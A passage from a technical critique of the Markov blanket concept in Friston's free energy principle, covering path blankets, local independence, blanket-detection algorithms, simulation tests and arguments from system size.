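Blankets could still exist in nature even if their probability is zero. Equilibrium also has zero probability when calculated this way, because detailed balance requires exact relations between the strengths of opposite influences. Yet an isolated body will reach equilibrium, since the laws of thermodynamics enforce those relations. Where a law of this kind applies, the distribution of real systems is not smooth. Arguing that exact blankets are common away from equilibrium would require a comparable mechanism that keeps a system's influences in the right relation as the system changes. Short-range interaction is the main candidate, but it does not enforce the relation exactly.

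A defender can also restrict the principle to systems that have a blanket, as Friston, Da Costa and Parr did, instead of arguing that blankets are common. *Dynamic Markov Blanket Detection for Macroscopic Physics Discovery* likewise describes the standard formulation as imposing blanket structure on the equations of statistical physics. But this restriction is hard to reconcile with the idea that everything that exists must have a blanket, unless an approximate blanket is enough.

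For approximate blankets, the distribution over systems does matter. Suppose an analyst accepts any partial correlation below 0.01. A canonical loop meets this threshold if every influence is 1/8 of the decay rate, which gives a partial correlation of 0.008, but not if every influence is 1/4 of the decay rate, which gives 0.036. Whether approximate blankets are rare therefore depends on how strongly real organisms are coupled to their surroundings and on how much dependence one is prepared to ignore.

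## The claim that the boundary holds between histories, not momentary states

The results so far concern the blanket's state at a single moment. In *The free energy principle made simpler but not too simple*, Friston and his co-authors also consider a blanket over paths, meaning whole histories of the system. In a path blanket, internal and external histories are independent given the blanket's entire history. They reason that a thing defined by a probability distribution lasts only as long as that distribution does, so one can work either with the steady state, which does not change, or with a distribution over paths. They call the path version "slightly more straightforward".

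For path blankets, conditional independence follows from the dynamics by a theorem with a short proof. The theorem requires no assumption about dissipation or circulating flow, but it requires a condition that some of the papers state incorrectly.

### Why the probability of a path splits in two

Suppose every variable has its own independent noise. Over a short time dt, variable i moves by f_i dt plus its noise, where f_i is its flow. The probability of a path from a given starting state x₀ is then a product over all the time steps and all the variables. Collecting the factors that belong to each variable gives

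p(path | x₀) = P_η P_s P_a P_μ,

−ln P_i = ∫ (dx_i/dt − f_i)² / (4Γ_i) dt + constant.

The integral measures how much noise it takes to push variable i along its path. Friston and colleagues include a further term, half the derivative of f_i with respect to x_i, but this term involves only variables that already appear in f_i. So P_i depends only on the histories of i and the variables that influence it.

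Friston's partition determines which histories those are:

| Factor | Histories it contains |
|---|---|
| P_η | η, s, a |
| P_s | η, s, a |
| P_a | s, a, μ |
| P_μ | s, a, μ |

The first two factors do not contain μ, and the last two do not contain η. The probability is therefore the product of an external part and an internal part, so the external and internal histories are independent given the histories of s and a and the starting state. The proof works for linear and nonlinear flows and for influences of any strength.

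### Why the present moment is not enough

The three-variable system in which b drives both η and μ has a path blanket but no steady-state blanket. Once the starting state no longer matters, its equations give

η(t) = M(t) + private noise

μ(t) = M(t) + private noise

M(t) = ∫₀^∞ e^(−u) b(t − u) du.

The shared part, M, is a running total of b's past in which older values count for less. The present value of b explains only half of M's variance, but the full history of b determines M exactly, so only the private noise remains unexplained.

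A partial record removes some of the dependence. If an observer knows b continuously over the last T units of time, the partial correlation between the present values of η and μ is

e^(−2T) / (4 + e^(−2T)).

| Record of b | Partial correlation of η and μ |
|---|---|
| Present value only | 0.20 |
| Last 0.5 time units | 0.084 |
| Last 1 time unit | 0.033 |
| Last 2 time units | 0.0046 |
| Last 3 time units | 0.0006 |
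| Entire past | 0 |

η and μ each take one time unit to lose 63% of a disturbance, so the record has to cover a few time units. It also has to be detailed, because recording b only once per time unit leaves a partial correlation of 0.065, however far back the record goes.

Even the earlier system with a fast blanket has an exact path blanket, because the boundary's history includes every kick that its present state no longer reflects.

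### The starting state

The theorem holds the starting state fixed. If η and μ start out dependent given b, knowing b's later history does not make them independent. Friston and colleagues deal with this by drawing the starting state from a steady state that has a Markov blanket, but this brings back the claim about momentary states that the path version was supposed to avoid.

A system does not need this assumption if its starting state eventually stops affecting it. The table above also shows how quickly the initial dependence fades if the three-variable system begins in its steady state at time −T. But in some systems the starting state has a lasting effect, as when two daughter cells inherit copies of the same genome. Conditioning on a complete record of what happened at their membranes since they divided would not remove the resemblance.

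### When both sides drive the same blanket variable

Now reverse the arrows in the three-variable system, so that η and μ both drive b and nothing drives either of them:

dη/dt = −η + noise

dμ/dt = −μ + noise

db/dt = −b + η + μ + noise

The inside and outside still do not influence each other directly, but the factor P_b now contains the square of (db/dt + b − η − μ). Expanding the square produces the term 2ημ, which cannot be written as the sum of an external part and an internal part.

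η and μ are independent when b is unknown. Their correlation is −1/7 (about −0.143) given the present value of b, and −0.155 given b's entire past, so conditioning on the history makes the dependence slightly stronger. If b has risen faster than its noise would explain and η was low, μ was probably high. This is the same effect as in the burglar alarm example, except that the evidence is a continuous recording of the alarm instead of a single ring.

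Friston's partition prevents this by dividing the blanket into sensory and active variables, none of which responds to both sides. For steady states, this division was never enough to guarantee a blanket, but for histories it is exactly what the proof needs. (Cross terms from several blanket variables can also cancel, but only if the influences and noise strengths stand in an exact relation to one another.)

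The literature does not always state the condition correctly. Friston and colleagues write it as

∂²f/∂η∂μ = 0,

and the same formula appears in their later paper on paths. It is too weak, because the flow enters the path probability squared. In the system above, the flow of b is −b + η + μ, whose mixed derivative is zero, and yet the histories of η and μ are dependent given b's. The explanation beside the formula is correct: no flow may depend on both internal and external states. But the summary that follows requires only that internal and external states do not influence each other, which is also true of the system above.

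An intuitive argument for path blankets has the same gap. It treats the blanket's known path as a fixed input to two separate systems. This would be right if an experimenter forced b along a chosen path, because b would then carry no information about η or μ. When b moves by itself, its path is also evidence about whatever drove it.

### How thick the boundary has to be

In a medium where each point acts only on its immediate neighbours, a boundary needs two layers to separate sensory from active states, because points on both sides would drive a single layer. The outside drives the outer, sensory layer and the inside drives the inner, active layer, though each layer may also act on the other. With independent noise, short-range interaction therefore guarantees a blanket between histories.

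This partly vindicates Friston's 2013 argument. The parents, children and co-parents that his matrix picks out are the right variables for a path blanket, because Pearl's rule does apply to the graph unrolled in time. In the nearest-neighbour medium, the parents and children form the inner layer and the co-parents form the outer one. Friston's mistake was to expect that conditioning on the present values of these variables would make internal and external states independent, when that requires conditioning on their histories.

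Pearson tested chemical spots at single moments and acknowledges that a blanket "may more naturally concern history". But a longer record of the net flow of chemicals across the edge would probably not help, because both sides affect the net flow, just as both sides affect b in the reversed system.

### An older result in statistics

Statisticians had studied the same problem for decades under the name "local independence". Process A is locally independent of process B if B's past does not help predict A's next change, given the pasts of A and any remaining processes. *Asymmetric Separation for Local Independence Graphs* (Didelez, 2012) traces the idea to Schweder's 1970 work on Markov processes, whose future depends on the past only through the present state.

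Local independence can hold in one direction only. *Graphical Models for Marked Point Processes based on Local Independence* (Didelez, 2007) cites a finding that women were more likely to develop a certain skin disease once menopause had started, but that the disease did not affect when menopause began. Menopause is therefore locally independent of the disease, but not the reverse. A missing arrow in Friston's partition represents this kind of one-way independence.

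Local independence in both directions does not guarantee that two processes have independent histories given the history of a third. In the reversed system, η does not help predict the next change in μ, nor μ the next change in η, but their histories are dependent given the history of b. Didelez gives a sufficient condition for independence between histories when the processes consist of discrete events. It uses a graph with an arrow for each influence and a link between any two processes that act on a common third, and then ignores the directions of the arrows. If every path between two groups in this graph passes through the blanket, their histories are independent given the blanket's history. Didelez points out that the rate of each event in the blanket can then depend on only one of the two groups, and credits Schweder with a similar property for Markov processes.

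The theorem on path blankets is thus largely a rediscovery of older work. This makes it more credible, since its mathematics does not depend on anything specific to the free energy principle. The older work also contains useful warnings.

One problem is unmeasured variables. Didelez imagines a programme in which nurses visit elderly people. The visits reduce hospital stays but have no direct effect on survival, while poor health raises the risk of both hospital stays and death. A researcher who knows each person's hospital history, but not their health, will find that the visits predict survival. A person who went to hospital despite a recent visit was probably seriously ill, whereas someone without a visit may have gone for something a nurse could have treated. In the same way, a hidden variable can break the conditional independence that a path blanket requires.

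The other concerns noise. Didelez assumes that no two processes change at the same instant, which plays the role of independent noise. A married couple's survival times break this assumption if both could die in the same car accident. A living cell breaks it constantly, because a molecule that leaves the cell lowers the amount inside and raises the amount outside at the same moment.

Didelez handles a simultaneous change by counting it as a separate type of event. For the cell, this suggests treating the crossings themselves as the blanket. Outward crossings are active events because their rate depends on the inside, and inward crossings are sensory events because their rate depends on the outside. The theorem applies if the full record keeps the two separate. Net flow is not enough, because it gives only the difference between them.

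### What the path version gains and gives up

*Path integrals, particular kinds, and strange things* (Friston, Da Costa and colleagues, 2022) rebuilds the free energy principle on path blankets. It assumes only that the flow stays the same over the period of interest, not that a steady state exists. This is a gain for a theory of living things, which grow, age and die. The blanket also no longer requires restrictions on circulating flow. The main criticisms of steady-state blankets do not apply to path blankets, and Aguilera and colleagues explicitly limited their study of chaotic systems and spin networks to the "traditional" version of the principle.

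Histories also suit the idea of inference better than momentary states do. People and tracking filters usually estimate a moving object's position from several observations. In the three-variable system, the best estimate of η from b's history is M, which accounts for a third of η's variance, while b's present value accounts for only a sixth.

But Friston and colleagues need new assumptions to turn a path blanket into an account of inference. They describe a path by its position, velocity, acceleration and all higher derivatives at a single instant. White noise doesn't have these derivatives, so they replace it with smooth noise. Their equations for the derivatives are exact when the flow is linear, but otherwise accurate only over short times.

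They also require different blanket histories to produce different most likely internal histories. Otherwise, one internal history would have to stand for two different beliefs about the outside. For nonlinear systems, they support this requirement by observing that many maps between spaces of histories meet it, but this does not show that a given organism's map does. The belief also belongs to the most likely internal history, which a noisy organism will not follow exactly. They suggest reading that history as an average over many repetitions, as when neuroscientists average a brain's responses to the same stimulus.

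Da Costa now regards a blanket over trajectories as the proper definition of a boundary, and adds that it "often" entails a blanket over states, though it does not in the three-variable system. A blanket over states does not entail one over trajectories either, because in an earlier example η and μ influenced each other directly but were still independent given the present state of b.

Da Costa also writes that path blankets always imply state blankets in systems that have smooth noise and can be described by derivatives. This depends on a broader meaning of "state" that includes every derivative at an instant. If a path is smooth enough for those derivatives to determine all of it, the state already contains the blanket's history. The claim does not restore a boundary defined by ordinary momentary values, such as the voltage across a membrane.

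The path version is also less informative than the original claim. The original claim was surprising because it would have linked two different properties of a system: its pattern of influences and independence in its steady state. A path blanket is close to a restatement of the influences themselves. Where it exists, it shows that inside and outside interact only through the blanket, but proving that it exists requires already knowing this about the dynamics.

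### Finding moving blankets in data

If the dynamics are unknown, one has to infer the blanket from observations. Jeff Beck and Maxwell Ramstead built an algorithm for this in *Dynamic Markov Blanket Detection for Macroscopic Physics Discovery* (2025). It allows the material that makes up the boundary to change over time, so it can follow a wave through water or an organism that replaces its own matter.

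The algorithm fits a model with two layers. The upper layer contains a few hidden variables for the environment, the boundary and the object. These variables follow linear equations with noise, in which the environment and object cannot directly influence each other. The lower layer contains the observed elements, such as particles or points along a fuse. At each moment, an element is labelled environment, boundary or object, and its measurements depend only on the hidden variables with the same label. An element cannot switch between environment and object without first belonging to the boundary.

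The algorithm alternates between estimating the labels and estimating the hidden variables, then updates the equations. Beck and Ramstead ran it at least ten times on each test system and kept the result with the best score on a measure of accuracy with a penalty for complexity. The penalty is essential because a system has a huge number of possible blankets. In a medium with local interactions, every element has a blanket at every moment.

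In three of the tests, the algorithm looked for a single object:

| System | Object | Boundary | Environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newton's cradle, most common result | the moving balls | balls during a collision | balls almost at rest |
| Newton's cradle, second most common | moving balls on one side | balls almost at rest | moving balls on the other side |
| Burning fuse | the flame | its front and back edges | burned and unburned fuse |
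| Lorenz system | motion around one lobe | the passage between lobes | motion around the other lobe |

Newton's cradle is a desk toy in which hanging balls transfer motion by colliding. A method that used fixed labels and the forces between the balls always found a single object centred on the middle ball, however the balls moved. The new algorithm grouped balls that moved together. In its most common solution, the boundary has no physical location most of the time because no balls are colliding, but the hidden boundary variables continue to evolve between collisions.

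The fuse result matters most to this debate because Friston's 2013 counterexample was a candle flame. Beck and Ramstead trained their algorithm on 200 simulated flames, using temperature, fuel and oxidiser at 200 places along the fuse. The algorithm followed the burning zone as it moved and stopped labelling an object when the flame went out. Some runs labelled the burned part of the fuse as the object, but these fitted less well. In the best solution, the object's hidden variable tracked how much heat the flame released, and the environment's tracked where the flame was.

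The fourth test used Particle Lenia, an artificial-life simulation in which particles attract and repel one another and form something like a cell. The algorithm could use up to 11 objects and found five: a disordered state, a simple and a complex membrane, and a loose and a tight nucleus. Some of these are the same structure at different stages.

These results show that the algorithm can divide a changing system in ways people find sensible, but they are weaker evidence that the systems have Markov blankets. The model assumes from the outset that object and environment don't directly influence each other, so any fit will have that structure. Beck and Ramstead also judge the labels mainly by how well they match human intuition. In the Lorenz test, the labels don't pick out separate things, because the algorithm tracks one moving point. The "object" and the "environment" are phases of a single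 motion and never exist at the same time.

The model also allows both the object and the environment to drive the same boundary variable. Beck and Ramstead argue that a known boundary path acts as "a known driving force" on two independent subsystems, but this overlooks that the path is also evidence about the object and environment that drove it. Their equations guarantee a path blanket only when the boundary can be divided into sensory and active parts, a special case they mention. Building that division into the algorithm would provide the missing guarantee.

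They also acknowledge that the algorithm's linear equations treat any nonlinear behaviour as noise, and that the labels drift towards uniform probabilities when no data constrain them. They therefore advise against relying on the algorithm for prediction, though it can sort past observations.

*Design, Cups, and Blankets* (Possati, 2026) adapts the algorithm to product design, with the surface of a cup as the main example. The original algorithm finds the boundary that best fits the data. Possati adds a penalty for boundaries that would prevent the object from serving its purpose, so the result depends on the designer's requirements as well as the physics. If the data contain no information, the requirements alone determine the type of boundary. Possati keeps the original pattern of influences, in which both sides drive the blanket, so the extended version has the same gap.

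### The cost of a boundary with a memory

A path blanket makes inside and outside conditionally independent only given the boundary's history, which the physical boundary usually does not retain. A cell's interior can therefore carry information about its surroundings that the membrane's present state lacks, even when everything that ever reached the interior came through the membrane.

One could try to give the boundary a memory of its own. In the three-variable system, a single extra variable would be enough:

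dM/dt = −M + b.

Given the present value of M, η and μ are exactly independent, so a steady-state blanket is possible if the boundary includes M. This holds only if M has no noise. If M is as noisy as η and μ, conditioning on M as well as b lowers the partial correlation between η and μ only from 0.20 to 0.17. A physical record would have to be much less noisy than the interior whose past it summarises.

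The need for a history also makes path blankets harder to test. Pearson points out that general-purpose estimates of conditional dependence become much less reliable as the number of variables grows, and each earlier moment adds more variables. In the chemical spots, the flows across the edge took about 60 time units to lose most of their correlation with their earlier values, so a useful record would have to be at least that long. An investigator can shorten the record by assuming a model of the dynamics, but the result then depends on how accurate the model is.

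## Whether simulated systems and very large systems have blankets

Friston supported the 2013 argument with a simulation of a "primordial soup", in which something like a cell forms by itself. Later researchers simulated smaller systems and measured how much dependence remained across the boundary at a single moment. They found that sparse connections did not guarantee a blanket. Defenders replied that the systems were too small, and that blankets become almost certain as the number of variables grows.

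### The primordial soup

The soup contains 128 subsystems that move on a plane like large molecules. Each has a position, a velocity and three "electrochemical" variables that follow the chaotic Lorenz equations. A subsystem responds to the average electrochemical state of the others within a distance of 1. Neighbours repel each other strongly at close range and attract each other weakly if their electrochemical states match. Friction slows the subsystems, a force pulls them towards the centre, and random noise disturbs them. Friston also stopped a randomly chosen third of the subsystems from influencing the others electrochemically.

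After simulating 2,048 seconds, Friston recorded in matrix A which subsystems had interacted at least once in the last 256 seconds, then used the matrix form of Pearl's rule to turn A into matrix B. The main eigenvector of B measures how strongly each subsystem belongs to the most interconnected cluster. Friston took the eight highest-scoring subsystems as internal and applied the rule to them to find their blanket. The blanket had 38 subsystems, and the remaining 82 were external.

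The internal subsystems sat close together with the blanket around them. No external subsystem interacted with an internal one, but the rule guarantees this for any eight subsystems chosen as internal, because it puts everything that interacts with them into the blanket.

Friston ran a statistical test for dependence, not conditional independence. He tried to predict how each external subsystem moved from patterns of internal electrochemical activity over the last 512 seconds. As a control, he repeated the analysis with the external motion reversed in time. Five of the 82 external subsystems were more predictable than any in the control, and the most predictable one was the furthest from the interior. In a further experiment, he disabled the electrochemical influence of the active, sensory or internal subsystems. In each case, the cluster fell apart within 512 seconds.

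These results show that the inside carries information about the outside and that the cluster depends on its own interactions to stay together, both of which Friston's theory requires. But a blanket also requires that internal activity add nothing to the prediction once the states of the 38 blanket subsystems are known, and Friston did not condition on those states. The contact record also covers only the second half of the period used for prediction, so some external subsystems may have touched internal ones during the first half.

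The theorem on path blankets does not apply to the soup, even though the noise is independent. Position determines which subsystems interact, so the motion of an internal subsystem depends on whether an external one has come within range. This dependence violates the theorem's conditions.

A later simulation, in *On Markov blankets and hierarchical self-organisation* (2020), starts with subsystems that already have blankets and "beliefs" about how they influence one another. It models how these subsystems assemble into larger ones, so it cannot show that short-range coupling alone produces blankets.

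### Two coupled Lorenz systems

In *Stochastic Chaos and Markov Blankets*, Friston, Heins and colleagues tried to derive a blanket from equations of motion. They coupled two three-variable Lorenz systems through their first variables, which form the blanket. The remaining two variables of one system are the exterior, and the remaining two of the other are the interior.

Nobody has a formula for the steady state of this system, so the paper replaces it with a similar system whose steady state has one. The paper fits polynomials to the original flow while requiring the steady state to be Gaussian, and calls this a Laplace approximation. The new system is still chaotic, and its flow is highly correlated with the original flow but not identical to it. The new system's Hessian has zeros between interior and exterior, so the new system has an exact blanket.

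They checked this by simulating the approximate system 128 times, for 500 seconds each, and computing partial correlations. The averages matched the pattern of the Hessian. However, the pair they plot as an example of convergence to zero is a weak test. The pair is the two systems' third variables, which are independent of everything else in the approximation, so their correlation would be zero even without conditioning on the blanket. The second variables are a harder test because they are strongly correlated across the blanket.

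The Gaussian form cannot represent an important dependence in the Lorenz equations, because a Gaussian distribution can represent dependence only as correlation. The third variable rises when the first two have the same sign, so a large value of the first, whether positive or negative, tends to go with a high value of the third. Over a long run the positive and negative cases cancel, which leaves zero correlation between the first and third variables despite their strong dependence. Friston, Heins and colleagues say that they do not claim a blanket for the original Lorenz systems, coupled or uncoupled.

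Aguilera, Poc-López and colleagues tested the coupled equations without the Gaussian approximation. They ran 10⁷ trajectories from random starting points, divided each of the six variables into 25 bins, and used the histogram to estimate the conditional mutual information between interior and exterior. The estimate was clearly above zero.

A histogram with 25 bins in each of six dimensions has about 244 million cells, or 24 for every trajectory. Data this sparse can create false dependence. If a combination of blanket and internal values occurs only once, it is paired with only one external value, so the internal value appears to determine the external one. As a check, the same analysis was run on two uncoupled Lorenz systems, where the true value is zero. The estimate was close to zero, so sparse data do not always make the method produce large false values.

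The control is good but imperfect, because the error depends on how many cells the trajectories visit, and coupling can change that number. A closer control would shuffle the internal states among trajectories with the same blanket values. The trajectories fall into only 625 blanket cells, with an average of 16,000 in each. Shuffling within these cells would remove any dependence across the blanket and leave almost everything else unchanged. Pearson used this type of control for the chemical spots, and the measured dependence was at least 21 standard deviations above the control.

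Two other details limit what we can conclude about organisms from the Lorenz result. The simulated equations have no noise, so the trajectories settle onto a fractal set with fewer than six dimensions. Finer bins would generally give a larger estimate of the dependence, so it has no fixed value to compare with other systems. The two papers also print the same coupling formula with opposite signs. The original has −½, which makes the first variables attract each other, while the test has +½, which makes them repel. The test is still a counterexample to the idea that sparse connections guarantee a blanket, but it does not measure how far the original pair is from having one.

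### Six spins

The second experiment by Aguilera, Poc-López and colleagues avoids the sampling problem. They used a kinetic Ising model, a network of spins that can each be up or down. At each step, one spin updates at random, with odds that depend on the spins that influence it. Six spins have only 64 joint states, so one can calculate the steady state exactly. Internal and external spins had no direct connections.

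When spins influence each other equally, the network reaches equilibrium, and both the conditional mutual information and the entropy production are zero. The researchers then drew the influences at random, so that the effect of one spin on another usually differed from the effect in return. The influences had a standard deviation of about 0.12, with a mean of about 0.17 in one set of networks and zero in another. Across 10⁴ random configurations at a range of temperatures, conditional mutual information tended to be higher where entropy production was higher, and was particularly high near the transition between ordered and disordered behaviour.

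This simulation gives the clearest evidence of the three, since its leak cannot be a statistical artefact. The link between the leak and entropy production is less certain. Lowering the temperature strengthens every influence in the network, which could raise both the leak and entropy production without one causing the other. The one-way ring of four variables produces entropy and still has an exact blanket.

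Aguilera, Poc-López and colleagues acknowledge that both of their systems have only six variables and that blankets might appear in larger ones, though they call that possibility speculation.

### The argument from size

Sakthivadivel (2022) tried to turn it into a theorem in *Weak Markov Blankets in High-Dimensional, Sparsely-Coupled Random Dynamical Systems*. He grants that strict blankets are too much to expect of things that eat, excrete and otherwise exchange matter with their surroundings, and proposes a "weak" blanket that allows a little dependence, or allows dependence only in variables that don't matter to the system's survival.

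To measure the remaining dependence, Sakthivadivel uses the sum that Heins and Da Costa derived for linear systems. If μ does not influence η, then H_ημ is proportional to

Ind = Σ_i Q_ηi H_iμ,

which Sakthivadivel calls the blanket index of the pair. In a system of n variables, the sum has n − 1 terms. Suppose that the terms are independent random numbers with a mean of zero, and that none is larger than h in size. The index is then at most h(n − 1). Dividing by this maximum gives a number X between −1 and 1, and a standard inequality for averages says that

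P(|X| > ε) < 2 exp(−(n − 1)ε²/2).

The probability that X exceeds any fixed threshold therefore falls exponentially as the system grows. The intuition, which also underlies Heins and Da Costa's argument about sparse matrices, is that two long lists of numbers chosen independently are almost always nearly orthogonal.

*On Bayesian Mechanics*, a review by Ramstead, Sakthivadivel and others, concludes from this that blankets are "ubiquitous" in large systems, though it accepts that they are rare in small ones. It says that the probability of the blanket index vanishing tends to one as a system grows, and notes that a teaspoon of water has about 10²³ molecules and a brain about 100 billion neurons.

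The theorem does not show this, because X is an average and the leak depends on the sum. With 10,000 terms that are each +h or −h with equal probability, X is typically about 0.01 but the sum is about 100h. For ε = 0.05, the inequality puts the chance of X exceeding the threshold below one in 100,000, but a sum as large as 499h would still be under the threshold. In a real system, no correlation exceeds 1, so the sum is bounded and h must shrink as n grows. Even then, a small X does not imply a small leak.

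In a thousand separate copies of the three-variable system, where b drives η and μ, only one of the 2,999 terms is non-zero for the η and μ of any one copy. X is therefore 1/2,999 in size, which looks like an excellent blanket, but the partial correlation within each copy is still 0.2, the same as in a single copy. Sakthivadivel acknowledges that the proof concerns relative size, but still concludes that it establishes the sparse coupling conjecture in the limit.

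The extension to nonlinear systems has a more basic fault. When Q varies from place to place, a blanket requires the sum to equal certain extra terms. Let Φ′ be those terms divided by the same maximum. As printed, the proof bounds the probability that |X| is both greater than Φ′ + ε and less than Φ′ − ε. No number satisfies both conditions when ε is positive, so nothing about blankets follows from the bound.

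### Are the two sides of a blanket like a random pair?

The assumption that the terms average out to zero also needs a physical reason. Sakthivadivel argues that large systems have many timescales, and that fast exchanges across a boundary average out for an observer who watches only the slow variables. Most entries of Q would then be zero at the slow scale.

However, fast exchanges can have lasting effects. In the earlier example with a fast blanket, an observer who ignores b sees two slow variables that receive the same random shocks. Separating the timescales turns the blanket into shared noise, which makes the two variables more dependent instead of averaging out their dependence.

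There is also a reason to expect the terms to have the same sign. Suppose N independent blanket variables each drive both η and μ with strength 0.1, and all decay rates and noise strengths are 1. If every blanket variable pushes η and μ in the same direction, the partial correlation given the whole blanket is

0.01N / (4 + 0.01N).

If the directions are random, the contributions mostly cancel and the numerator is typically about 0.01√N.

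| Blanket variables | Same direction | Random directions (typical size) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0025 | 0.0025 |
| 100 | 0.20 | 0.02 |
| 10,000 | 0.96 | 0.01 |

The argument from size works reasonably well in the last column but fails in the middle one, where a hundred leaks, each almost undetectable on its own, add up to the same partial correlation as in the original three-variable system.

Which column is closer to a real organism depends on the mechanism. A chemical that diffuses out of a membrane raises the concentration on both sides, so its effects have the same sign. In a network with both excitatory and inhibitory connections, the signs might be close to random. No general theorem about large systems can give the answer, because it depends on how the boundary affects its two sides. Sakthivadivel's extension to partly dependent terms does not help, because it still assumes a mean of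 zero. The paper suggests that a small non-zero mean would be harmless, but that is true only of the average, because the sum grows in proportion to the number of terms.

### When every pair looks independent

Even if every internal variable is almost independent of every external one, the internal variables as a whole may depend strongly on the external ones. Suppose a single blanket variable b drives N external and N internal variables, each with strength 1, and each of these variables has its own noise. There are no other couplings, and all the decay rates are again 1.

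| Variables on each side | Partial correlation of one pair, given all other variables | Correlation of the two sides' averages, given b | Conditional mutual information (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.02 |
| 10 | 0.043 | 0.71 | 0.36 |
| 100 | 0.005 | 0.96 | 1.29 |
| 1,000 | 0.0005 | 0.996 | 2.42 |

The last two columns show that the blanket gets much worse as the system grows. A test of individual pairs would indicate the opposite, because the second column falls towards zero and so does each pair's blanket index, even when it isn't divided by its maximum.

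All 2N variables carry a trace of b's past that b's present value does not fully reveal. In any single variable, the variable's own noise largely hides this trace. Averaging over many variables removes the noise and keeps the trace, so the interior as a whole becomes a very good record of how b affected the exterior. The pairwise figure falls because the other variables already provide almost all the information that any one variable could add.

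Exact zeros in H would not have this problem, but near-zeros do not show that the two sides as wholes are nearly independent given the blanket unless one also knows how many there are and how they combine. This matters for the idea that a weak blanket need only cover the slow, large-scale variables on which survival depends, because temperatures, concentrations and firing rates are averages over many small parts, and this kind of residual dependence is largest between averages.

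So a large system can have a good approximate blanket, but size alone doesn't give it one. The teaspoon of water doesn't support the argument from size either, because water at rest is close to equilibrium, where short-range forces produce blankets whether there are a hundred molecules or 10²³. A working brain is not at equilibrium, and some of its connections are long-range.

### Tests in larger systems

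Pearson's study of chemical spots is the largest direct test so far. The simulated surface has 1,024 × 1,024 points with two concentrations at each, or about two million variables, all with short-range interactions. Conditioning on the concentrations at a spot's edge removed only about a fifth of the dependence between the spot's interior and a ring outside it. If large size were enough to produce a blanket, a thin boundary like this should have served as one.

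In one set of 1,000 runs with about 567,000 observations, the correlation between interior and ring was −0.23, and −0.18 after conditioning on the flow of chemicals across the edge. The remaining correlation had the same sign in 999 of the runs. Pearson also considered crowding, stage of life, the size and shape of the spots, and changes across the whole surface as possible explanations, but none of them explained it.

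Pearson compared averages over regions. Averaging cannot create dependence, so for a fixed description of the boundary, the complete interior and exterior must share at least as much information as their averages do. A more detailed description of the boundary could remove more of this dependence, so the result is strong evidence against the boundaries Pearson tried but weaker evidence against every thin boundary.

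Recent work in statistical physics explains why a thicker boundary brings the inside and outside closer to conditional independence. Chen and Grover (2026), in *Markov length can diverge in systems whose universal physics is spatially Markovian*, consider a block of material, a shell of thickness L around it, and everything beyond the shell. At equilibrium with short-range interactions, the conditional mutual information between the block and the region beyond the shell, given the shell, is exactly zero once the shell is thicker than the interaction range. They then add a small force of strength ε that breaks detailed balance and calculate how much dependence it creates.

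To leading order, the leak is proportional to ε². How it changes with thickness depends on a race between two processes. The disturbance has to spread across the shell to connect the two sides, and meanwhile it decays. If it decays at a rate γ that does not depend on the size of the system, and spreads at a limited speed v, then

conditional mutual information ≲ ε² exp(−2κL), with κ = λγ/(v + γ),

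where λ describes how sharply influence falls off beyond the distance it has had time to travel. Faster decay makes the shell more effective, and faster spreading makes it less so. Each extra layer reduces the leak by the same factor.

This is a better argument for approximate blankets than the one from high dimension. It starts from short-range interactions and covers whole regions, so it accounts for small dependencies between pairs of variables. It also shows that adding layers to the shell quickly improves the blanket, while adding distant variables does not. However, the result applies only to systems near equilibrium, and living things may be far from it.

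The exponential improvement also requires disturbances to die out quickly everywhere. At a critical point, where a material is on the verge of changing phase, large-scale fluctuations die out very slowly. Chen and Grover show that the leak then generally falls only as a power of the thickness. In a model they solved exactly, with a small inner block, it falls as the sixth power, so doubling the thickness divides the leak by 64. That is still a fast decline, but adding a fixed thickness no longer shrinks the leak by a fixed factor. The six-spin networks also leaked most near a transition, although they are too small to have a true critical point. Conserved quantities can have a similar effect away from criticality, because a surplus that cannot be destroyed has to spread out slowly.

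The required thickness can also grow with time, so a buffer that separates two regions well at first may later be too thin. *Universal Scaling of Conditional Mutual Information in Classical Stochastic Dynamics* (2026) studies one-dimensional models in which the distance over which the leak decays keeps growing, both at a critical point and in a phase where all activity eventually dies out.

A thick blanket is a less natural boundary for an organism. The band that completely screened off Pearson's spots was slightly wider than a spot's radius, so around a round spot it covers about 3.6 times the spot's area. Most of the band is therefore material that one would normally call the environment.

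## Whether a blanket is enough to treat a system as an agent

According to the free energy principle, if a system has an exact blanket, its internal states look as if they hold beliefs about the outside, and its active states look as if they act on those beliefs. Da Costa and colleagues give the clearest derivation, for systems with a Gaussian steady state. Most of the mathematics is sound, but it supports much less than the words "belief" and "action" suggest.

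### From blanket states to beliefs

A blanket state does not fix what is happening on either side of it, but it does fix an average. If all the variables have a mean of zero, the average external and internal states that go with a blanket state b are

η̄(b) = Σ_ηb Σ_bb⁻¹ b

μ̄(b) = Σ_μb Σ_bb⁻¹ b.

Da Costa and colleagues give vision as an example. A pattern of light on the retina, together with the direction of gaze, goes with an average scene outside and an average pattern of activity in the visual cortex. If each average pattern of activity goes with only one average scene, an observer can read the scene off the activity. The function that does this is the synchronisation map,

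σ(μ) = Σ_ηb Σ_μb⁻ μ,

where Σ_μb⁻ is a pseudo-inverse, a substitute for the inverse that also works for matrices without one.

They then assign each internal state μ a belief, which is a Gaussian distribution over external states η with mean σ(μ) and the true variance of η given the blanket state b. When μ equals its average for the current b, this belief equals the true distribution of η given b, and free energy is at its minimum for that b.

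In the symmetric three-variable system, where b exchanges influences of ½ with both η and μ, the averages of η and μ given b are both b/2, so the map is σ(μ) = μ. When b is 2, the average internal state is 1, which encodes the correct belief that η has a mean of 1 and a variance of 1.

A single value of μ is a much worse guess about η than the average of μ given b, because μ scatters around that average. Its mean squared error is 2, compared with 1 for the best guess from b and 1.5 for always guessing zero, so this interior's momentary "belief" is worse than no information. Averaging μ over n separate occasions with the same b lowers the error to 1 + 1/n, which is better than always guessing zero once n is at least 3. An experimenter can average in this way, but an organism cannot repeat the same moment, so it would need many internal variables to average over instead.

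### When the map exists

The map exists only if any two blanket states with the same average internal state also have the same average external state. With one variable in each group, this holds whenever the interior depends on the blanket at all. Da Costa and colleagues show that in larger systems it holds with probability 1 if the dependences between interior and blanket are random and there are at least as many internal variables as blanket variables.

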